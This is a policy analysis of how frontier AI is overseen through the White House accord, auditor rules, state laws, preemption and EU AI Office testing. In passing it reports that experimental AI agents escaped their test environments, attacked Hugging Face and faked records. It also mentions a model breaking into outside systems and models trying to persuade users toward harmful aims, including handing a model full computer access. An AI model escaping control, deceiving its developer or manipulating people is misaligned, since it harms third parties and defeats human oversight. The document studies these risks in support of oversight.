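The clause on auditors is weaker. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer designs a monitor to read 5% of what its AI agents do, and it reliably does so. An auditor could truthfully report that the control is operating as intended even if the other 95% contained an escape attempt. A good auditor would also ask whether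 5% is enough, but the clause doesn't require it.

The clause also doesn't set up a neutral way to appoint the auditor, so each company can choose its own. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could therefore later assess them. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real, and two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

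Hardly anyone outside the tech companies that signed an accord to "self-police" AI development can check whether they keep to it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump suggested that a committee of about 10 people would watch over the accord and promised to name someone to oversee it.

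The administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on the first deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

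The dates make the accord more concrete, but a company can meet the deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract, and Stan notes that the audits themselves have no deadline. The order is also odd, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls those auditors will examine.

Of the four links between a test and a decision, the accord is strongest on getting a finding to someone who can act. A board committee can delay a release, which METR and the US center cannot do. But the four commitments don't include publishing the auditor's report, so if the committee ignores a warning, outsiders may never know.

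Nonprofits could improve the accord with little effort while the companies are still negotiating with auditors. They could ask each signatory who its auditor is, what other business they do together, what the audit leaves out, and whether the auditor may publish. Desai wants companies and assessors to disclose most of this. A company that refused to answer these questions would reveal something about its audit. AVERI or a similar group could offer a standard contract with publication rights and a broader test than "operating as intended". The accord leaves room for turning its four steps into law, so good practices that the companies adopt now might later become the legal minimum.

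### Competing with AI companies for staff

All of these arrangements need people who can examine the most advanced models, and most of those people could earn more at the companies that build the models. Barnes said the main constraint on METR's work was hiring excellent researchers and engineers, which was difficult partly because of fundraising, as AI companies' pay was rising so fast. METR needs such people because developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how a model was trained, and someone who hasn't kept up with the research may not notice what an argument leaves out.

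Extra money therefore pays for fewer new researchers than one might expect. Suppose a nonprofit employs 20 researchers at $400,000 each, for a total of $8 million a year, and wants to hire five more, who have offers from AI companies and won't come for less than $600,000. If the nonprofit pays only the newcomers that much, they cost $3 million a year. If it raises everyone to $600,000 to avoid resentment, its payroll grows to $15 million, and each new researcher in effect costs $1.4 million a year.

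Money can also move evaluators between organizations without adding any. If two donors fund different organizations and those organizations bid for the same ten people, salaries go up and the number of evaluations barely changes. A fund or clearinghouse with tens of millions of dollars would face the same shortage on a larger scale. Training new people avoids this problem but takes years. Some researchers will accept lower pay for work they believe in, especially if they can publish it, so an organization that signs away its right to publish may also find it harder to hire.

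The accord has made the shortage more urgent, because six of the world's richest companies are now looking for auditors at once. AVERI doesn't do audits. Under the accord, companies should "partner with" an auditor but aren't explicitly required to pay it, so METR could in principle be one. But METR's donors would then be covering a cost that the companies can easily afford. That would be worthwhile only if METR found things a paid auditor would miss, or published things a paid auditor would keep quiet. Otherwise the work will probably go to commercial firms, whose experience is mostly in cybersecurity and internal controls. Desai, who runs one of these firms, accepts that this experience alone doesn't qualify a firm to assess every part of an AI system.

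## Turning to state governments in the United States

Nobody can fine a company for breaking its White House Accord promise to hire an auditor, but a state government could make that promise a legal duty. States have powers that the US center lacks: they can require AI developers to publish how they manage risk, subpoena documents, sue over broken rules, and give outside assessors a right to see a company's records.

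State laws also explicitly cover loss of control, unlike the center's task list. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives New York's definition of catastrophic risk, which closely follows California's. The term means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

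### SB 53 and its gap

California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the country's first law regulating developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. Its main duties apply to companies that train very large models and take in more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report on each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. Most of these requirements took effect on January 1, 2026, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

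One version of the bill also required a yearly independent audit, with the results going to the state attorney general. Legislators dropped the audit requirement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026).

Developers have to follow frameworks that anyone can read, so outsiders can check whether they keep their promises. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law, but a nonprofit can compare a company's published promises with its conduct, which takes few resources and no special access.

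It only works for what the law covers, though. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without triggering any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. That would help, but SB 53's definition of an incident is also too narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software company usually causes neither. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A regulator might argue that the agents' faked records qualify, but a company's lawyers would probably disagree.

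### Who can assess AI systems in California

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which start to settle who is qualified to audit an AI developer, a question the White House Accord left open.

SB 813 creates a legal category called the independent verification organization, or IVO. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law and its earlier drafts. An IVO is an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing how to measure them. It can be a company, a university or a nonprofit. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the agency then has a year to write its criteria. At a minimum, it must consider whether an applicant can:

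- assess the risks of an AI system "in operation" and identify the measures and methods behind the assessment;
- employ or hire people with enough technical expertise;
- manage conflicts of interest (an IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result);
- stay free of that company's control when it reaches its conclusions.

The fee rule prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but a developer can still choose its own IVO and decline to rehire it, so the IVO still has a reason to be lenient. The words "in operation" could also exclude models that are still being tested, such as the experimental OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. The agency could read the phrase broadly enough to cover a company's internal use of a model, and a safety group should ask it to.

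Each IVO will report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it has to explain why and keep the full version for five years. The reports cover the assessors themselves, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish the assessors' findings.

The law explicitly says that no developer has to use an IVO. By July 2026 California legislators had repeatedly tried to require independent AI audits, in SB 53 and in bills on chatbots and health care, but none of the requirements had become law. Business groups had argued that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and had no agreed standards or professional discipline. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may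 audit and how. On this view, the law leaves IVOs optional because California is creating the profession first so that it can require audits later. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that she expected the laws to be a first step towards "more required or expected audits."

AB 1405 is stricter, but it applies to auditors, not developers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. Registered auditors can't look for a job with a company while auditing it or retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

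These rules are looser than those in a 2025 draft, which barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version replaced these fixed periods with a general ban on interests that would reasonably impair independence, which is more flexible but harder to enforce.

SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model would try to escape its developer's control may not fit that definition. Evaluators such as METR could therefore probably keep testing models without registering, but the state's approval of an auditor would be little evidence that the auditor can run this kind of test.

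California's deadlines are also late. The state does not have to publish its criteria for IVOs until a year after the companies in the White House Accord are due to hire auditors, and it does not have to open the registry until a year after that.

### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. By April 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had replaced the text with a plan from Fathom, a nonprofit that official records list as the bill's sponsor. The plan then changed several times.

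| Version | Who would designate assessors | What a developer would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | The attorney general | A defense against most claims for injury or property damage |
| Amended 2025 | The attorney general | A presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut |
| January 2026 | A new state AI commission | No special protection in court |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | A way to show that it exceeded minimum standards |
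| Final law | The Government Operations Agency | An audit that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit |

Consumer groups and trial lawyers attacked the liability defense. Under the first version, a developer with a certified model was liable only for intentional misconduct. One coalition said that if an armed AI drone accidentally shot down a passenger plane, the developer would owe the victims nothing. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts could already take a good safety assessment into account. A Senate committee's analysis agreed with much of this. It warned that a certified developer would have little economic reason to keep looking for new dangers, and that assessors competing for clients might lower their standards.

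The coalition also doubted whether any organization in the country, "other than perhaps the sponsor," could meet the requirements. It was therefore fair to question Fathom's interest in the bill, though the final law gives Fathom no special position and the agency will write the criteria.

The technology industry had other complaints. TechNet, a trade group, wanted California to rely on established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The California Chamber of Commerce argued in 2026 that a seven-member commission could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission's standards would go through the state's normal rulemaking process.

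The bill had enough votes at every stage. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists votes of 10–0 in the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025 and 5–2 in the Senate Appropriations Committee in January 2026. The full Senate then passed the bill by 31 to 7. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic funder, wrote in support of both bills, and the advocacy group Encode persuaded McNerney to give the legislature two of the commission's appointments. The commission was later removed from the bill.

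Dropping the liability defense removed developers' strongest reason to volunteer for audits. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of owing $500 million for harm caused by its model (both numbers are invented). Full immunity would be worth about $5 million a year, far more than the $1 million or so that a thorough audit costs. Under the final law, an audit is only one piece of evidence. If it lowered the developer's chance of losing in court by a tenth, it would be worth only $500,000, so the developer would save money by skipping it.

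I think the opponents were still right about immunity, at least for catastrophic risks. Tests for loss of control are immature, so a developer needs to keep looking for what the assessor missed. The 2025 drafts required each assessor to explain how it would deal with specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, and AI models that act autonomously or copy themselves out of a company's systems. The final law names no dangers, a change that drew less notice but did more damage. An organization that knows how to check a hiring tool for errors could now argue that it has the required expertise in AI risk.

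The agency could fix this in its criteria. It has to consult working groups that include "AI safety experts," which gives nonprofits a legal way to take part, and a few months of one good researcher's time might be enough to get a separate test of competence for catastrophic risks. Nonprofits could also ask that an IVO keep the right to publish its conclusions. Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026, which the Assembly committee quotes, would have evaluators publish a review of each developer's risk report and state where they disagree with it.

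### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53. The act covers the same companies as SB 53 and requires similar frameworks and reports, but it also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Every three months, large developers must send this office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. METR had to negotiate with four companies to study those risks.

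Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert law enforcement or a public safety agency within 24 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe it, so the deadline is little use if the developer isn't monitoring for incidents. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

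The office's power to write rules may matter more than the deadline. The office can add reporting requirements, including for information after an incident, so a nonprofit could ask it to require a report whenever a model escapes a test environment, even if nobody gets hurt. Companies would challenge a rule that stretched the law too far, but the office can adopt a rule without a new vote in the legislature.

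The final act does not require an independent audit. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its report on each new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none would have to say so, which creates some pressure to use them, but not much. Most of what the office learns will stay confidential. From January 2028 it must report to the governor and the legislature, using anonymized and combined information about incidents.

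New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Even the smallest company the law counts as a large developer takes in $1 million in less than a day. The fine alone will therefore rarely change a decision about releasing a model, and the embarrassment of a public lawsuit probably matters more.

Illinois went further by becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026 with the public support of OpenAI and Anthropic. Auditors get access to all the materials they reasonably need, and they must disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full reports, and the developer gives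 the public a high-level summary.

Latham & Watkins (2026) report that the maximum penalties are the same as in New York and that audits start on January 1, 2028. The local radio station Rewind 93.5 reported that lawmakers had pushed the date back from 2027 and that, after Anthropic, Secure AI and others raised concerns, they had clarified who could be an auditor.

An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has substantially complied with the law, much of which requires the company to follow a framework it wrote itself. The White House Accord has a similar weakness. But the Illinois auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and report every material deviation to people who can sue. I think this is the most useful state law so far for reducing catastrophic risk, even though it doesn't require the auditor to test a model.

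Other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia has passed a law to study IVOs. In its letter against SB 813, TechNet warned of conflicting rules, saying that Ohio was considering an IVO bill and Connecticut a pilot program. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees less conflict, arguing in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. This seems right for disclosure, since a framework published for California can be read anywhere, but it is less true of enforcement, which depends on three attorneys general.

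### Whether states can do the work

No state has anything like the British institute. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals the US center's entire annual appropriation, and the money would pay for registering auditors, not testing models. Illinois avoids part of this problem by charging developers fees to cover the cost of running its law.

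States also have no routine access to classified information and may not even learn what federal testers have found about a model's ability to help with biological weapons. This matters less for loss of control, because the best evidence is usually in a company's own logs, which a state can demand.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, four months after the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable," that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that it misled the public about its precautions.

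The complaint's first page cites two laws, both much older than SB 53. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other allows public officials to act against a public nuisance, a doctrine that states have also used against polluters. SB 53 isn't cited there, which makes sense if the attack fell outside its disclosure rules. The complaint shows that a state doesn't need an AI law to take an AI company to court. But the older laws are harder to use than a clear duty to report would be, because a judge has to decide what counts as unfair or as a nuisance when an AI agent breaks into someone's computer.

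According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, whereas METR's investigators had studied only one attack. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment but printed no reply in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, so these are one side's claims. If the case goes ahead, a court can order OpenAI to produce more material.

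A lawsuit comes after the harm, however, and can take years. It may deter other companies, but it won't reveal a dangerous model before release. Bonta's office needs people who can read an agent's logs and tell whether the company's explanation makes sense. The office is adding some through a new AI oversight program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Outside evaluators could help as expert witnesses or by training staff. A group that wants OpenAI's voluntary cooperation might hesitate, since a company is likely to cut off access for a group that testifies against it.

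Some Republican attorneys general are also interested in enforcement. Pennsylvania's joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI after the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Florida's sued OpenAI before California did, but over deception and harm to users, especially children, rather than catastrophic risk (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

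### Preemption

Congress could end all of this by overriding the state laws, which is called preemption. In 2025 Congress considered a 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Bonta lobbied against the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept such laws. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, since that takes an act of Congress, a federal rule that Congress has authorized, or a court ruling. But it can discourage small states from passing AI laws.

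Companies can also challenge state laws in court. xAI has sued California over a law on disclosing training data and Colorado over its broader AI law, both on constitutional grounds (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). If judges decide that a state can't force a developer to describe its training data, another developer could try a similar argument against the frameworks that SB 53 requires.

A more attractive version of preemption would replace state rules with stronger federal ones. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined a clause overriding state law with a federal system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) that would require more of large developers than any state does. They would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year to judge whether their framework was adequate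 and whether they followed it. The IVO would see unredacted records and talk to staff.

The US center would license the IVOs and receive their results. Officials have already narrowed that center's tasks and stopped its reports on American models. If it licensed lenient assessors or ignored their findings, states that had lost their powers could do little about it. A safety group should therefore care more about how a federal law preempts state law than about whether it does. A federal minimum that states can exceed would add protection almost regardless of its quality. A federal maximum would add protection only if it were better than Illinois's audits and Bonta's subpoenas combined, and stayed better under later administrations.

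As of early December 2026, Congress had passed neither. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* counted three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, including a revised bill from Trahan, and found that none would override stronger state laws. So the immediate threat has receded, but Congress could change course before the first compulsory Illinois audit, which is still more than a year away.

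Funders can allow for this by favoring work that would still be useful under a federal system. The June draft used the same IVO concept as SB 813, so a federal system could later use good criteria developed in California for judging an assessor's competence, and could employ people who had learned to do the assessments there. A special reporting rule in New York would be much less useful after preemption, but it may still be a good investment because it costs little and could produce information years before Congress acts.

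## Supporting the EU AI Office and other foreign bodies

Congress can override an Illinois law but not a European one. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and require a developer to fix a model or take it off the market. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address loss of control, along with chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking and harmful manipulation. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas a violation of California's SB 53 costs at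 most $1 million.

The Office has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on safety* gives a similar figure. The think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Outsiders can fill part of this gap by winning contracts, building tests, lending experts or serving as experts themselves, and helping decide what vague rules mean.

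### What the Office has done with its powers

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models that pose systemic risks got extra questions about their heavier duties. More than 30 companies received requests (Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*), nearly one for each person in the evaluation unit. The Commission did not name the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)).

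On September 11, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office had first judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. METR's investigators could only ask for more information.

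It isn't clear that the law covers these incidents, though. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes from a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree. They probably disagree because the Act's duties mostly apply to models a company puts on the European market, while nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased internal model. On a narrow reading, the Office would have the least power over the kind of internal use that METR's Frontier Risk Report examined. A nonprofit with good lawyers could help by publishing a careful argument for the broader reading before a company's lawyers settle the matter in court.

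By late November, the only publicly known enforcement steps were questions, not fines or recalls. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. Three months is early to expect a penalty, but a slow regulator is a problem when developers release new models every few months.

### Contracts to build the Office's tests

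The Office buys much of its technical knowledge. In 2025 it offered six contracts worth €9.08 million in total, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The LessWrong post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* encouraged safety groups to apply. It listed €2 million for hacking risks, €1.8 million each for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and €1.2 million each for manipulation and for wider social risks. That leaves about €1.1 million for the sixth contract, which covers software for testing AI agents.

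The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), lists roughly the same work for each of the five risks. A contractor holds workshops with the Office to determine how the harm could happen and the threshold at which it becomes serious. The contractor then builds new tests, adapts public ones, and writes a standard procedure for using them. It also briefs officials regularly on new models and incidents, and does harder jobs, such as red-teaming, on request.

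Safety nonprofits won a good share of the work. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads the CBRN work for three years, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). A group led by a consultancy won the work on social risks, which runs to the end of 2028 (Technopolis Group, *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, 2026).

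In late 2025, the Commission hired METR, EquiStamp (a testing company) and Epoch AI (a nonprofit that tracks AI progress) to build tools that help officials judge how the risk of loss of control changes over time. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) found the contracts in procurement records. METR's part is the advisory contract mentioned earlier, so it doesn't seem to be testing models for the Office.

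If this contract also runs for three years, it is worth €600,000 a year, about the price of one or two of the most basic audits, which is little for such a serious risk. But if the Commission appointed METR as one of its independent experts, METR would have legal powers behind it when it went into a company. It might hesitate, because its other work depends on the same companies' goodwill.

The tender requires the new tests to be private to the Commission. As with DualChem, secrecy keeps models from learning the answers. But if the Office built a good test for loss of control and then stopped using it, outsiders might not find out, and the contractor might not be free to run it elsewhere. Future bidders could ask for the right to publish their methods, and to reuse the test if the Office drops it.

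Contracts with several governments also protect the nonprofits. SecureBio won a contract for biological tests from the US center before it won the European one (SecureBio, 2026). If either government lost interest, the other would still be paying people who know how to do this work.

### FAR.AI's persuasion test

FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation contract, and its earlier research shows what a regulator could gain from an outside test. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) tested whether models would try to talk people into terrible things when told to. The researchers told one model to persuade a user of a statement. A second model played the user, and a third read the conversation and judged whether the first had tried to persuade. The 600 topics ranged from "cake is better than pie" to abducting people for ransom.

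They tested twelve models from five developers, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen. Every model argued for the harmless statements, and many also argued for the harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the simulated user to join the Islamic State. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade the user in around 30% of cases on the worst topics. GPT-4o refused on 10 to 40% of the clearly harmful topics, but almost never refused after the researchers retrained it on harmful examples. Models that behave this way typically refuse when someone asks directly for help with the same crime, so ordinary refusal tests miss the problem.

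FAR.AI disclosed the problem to Google, which started work on a fix. By the time Kowal and colleagues published in August 2025, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less likely to argue for extreme positions than the versions they had tested first. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) attributes this drop to FAR.AI's disclosure and cites it as background for a grant for FAR.AI's work on manipulation.

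The fall did not last. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test in February with newer models:

| Model | Attempts on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (older) | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Almost all |
| GPT-5.1 | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Under 10% |

Over the previous year, the rate for Gemini Pro models had swung sharply from one release to the next, with no overall trend. So even the original fall may be due less to the disclosure than it seems. Founders Pledge's review doesn't mention the retest, though it came out months later.

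The test measures only whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds, and testing that on real people would be unethical for topics like these. The results also depend on the settings. When the researchers removed two sentences from their instructions, one of which told the model to argue as if its life depended on it, Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75%. When they let it reason for longer, the rate fell to about 25%. In its own tests, Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models. Google saw no evidence that the model was better at manipulating, but Kowal and colleagues point out that the sample was too small to tell.

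Much of this is misuse, and some of it is far from catastrophic. The category closest to loss of control covers statements about undermining human control, such as telling the user to give the model full access to a computer system. It is relevant because a model might well begin to escape its developer's control by persuading an employee to help. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved on this category too, but they still refused only 15 to 20% of the time on it and on conspiracy theories.

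All of these models are now out of date, but the pattern is a strong argument for giving such tests to a regulator. A nonprofit that reports a problem may get one release fixed, but it can't make the developer check the next one. Founders Pledge says Google was the only major developer whose safety framework formally tracked manipulation, but Google's model still did worst of the three new ones. The AI Office could run the test on every major release, with fixed settings, and demand an explanation when the results got worse.

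Apart Research, another nonprofit, was preparing for the same job. Founders Pledge describes a six-month task force that ran manipulation tests for the Office and was meant to produce the measurements officials would need before August 2. Founders Pledge wrote this before the deadline, so it's unclear whether the Office uses the measurements.

It is unclear whether either grant added much, because the Commission can afford to pay for its own tests. A donor who covers the shortfall also makes it easier for the Commission to keep its budget small. The best justification for the grants is timing, since public procurement is slow and the deadline was fixed, but that justification is weaker now that the deadline has passed.

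### Experts and the meaning of "appropriate"

People can help the Office without joining its staff. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it, can alert it to systemic risks, and helps design evaluation methods, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PIs Sahar & Maksym join EU AI Act* (2026). The Office has also appointed Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser. A separate advisory forum includes companies and civil society, and in November its members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two chairs.

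The panel's power to raise an alert could matter a great deal, because an evaluator who finds something worrying and gets no answer from the developer can take it to a panel member, who can formally raise it with the regulator. Employees can report violations of the Act themselves through a secure tool. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, some may prefer that to talking to an evaluator.

Commenting on codes of practice takes even fewer resources. The EU's code promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to their three access levels, so that best practice is black-box access and the state of the art adds access to some of the model's internals. If the Office adopted the state-of-the-art reading for any model with a big jump in abilities, a regulator would secure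 the access that most evaluators now have to negotiate with each company. A well-argued 20-page submission could bring this about, though the big developers will also send submissions.

The Office also needs help with definitions. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Office has to judge developers partly by their own criteria for what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices that developers would have to disclose, though they could still make the choices themselves. This seems especially useful for loss of control. For example, a developer that stopped testing after three days because its release date had come would have to disclose that.

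### The international network and its smaller members

A nonprofit could also support the institutes in Canada, France, Singapore and several other countries. Those three countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with Australia, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU, which takes part through the AI Office. The members set up the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but in late 2025 they also dropped "safety" from its name.

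The network's third joint testing exercise, in July 2025, was about AI agents, and the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Such exercises mostly help the institutes check whether they get the same results from the same test.

The smaller institutes' publications in 2026 have been advice. Singapore's post covers how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and users, whereas most tests look only at the underlying model. It recommends using realistic test environments and measuring how a system reached a result as well as the result itself. The French institute's advice, discussed earlier, covers what to do with too little time and money.

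The Canadian post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is the most detailed. It recommends that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and give a margin of error with almost every score. If a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, for example, the plausible range is 74 to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better. The post also suggests sharing sensitive findings in layers. The public would get a general description, while a working method for getting around a model's safeguards would go only to the developer or to trusted bodies such as the network's members. That would give a nonprofit somewhere to send a dangerous finding if its own government wasn't interested.

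The Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes mainly coordinate and write guidance. None of this work involves testing frontier models before release, and nothing in these publications suggests that any of the three has nearly as much access to models as the British institute. A donor who wants more scrutiny of the next dangerous model shouldn't expect to get it by funding the smaller institutes, although a modest grant might help one of them specialize, for instance in maintaining test questions that no developer has seen.

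### Whether a foreign body can replace an American one

The best argument that the EU AI Office can influence American developers is that they want European customers. A company that earns a fifth of its €20 billion turnover in the EU would lose €4 billion a year by leaving, far more than the largest possible fine, so it would probably stay and answer the Office's questions. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that larger developers had been hesitant to share information before the Office could compel them. If the Office then found a dangerous flaw, the developer would probably fix it everywhere, because keeping an unsafe version just for Americans would be hard to defend and not much cheaper.

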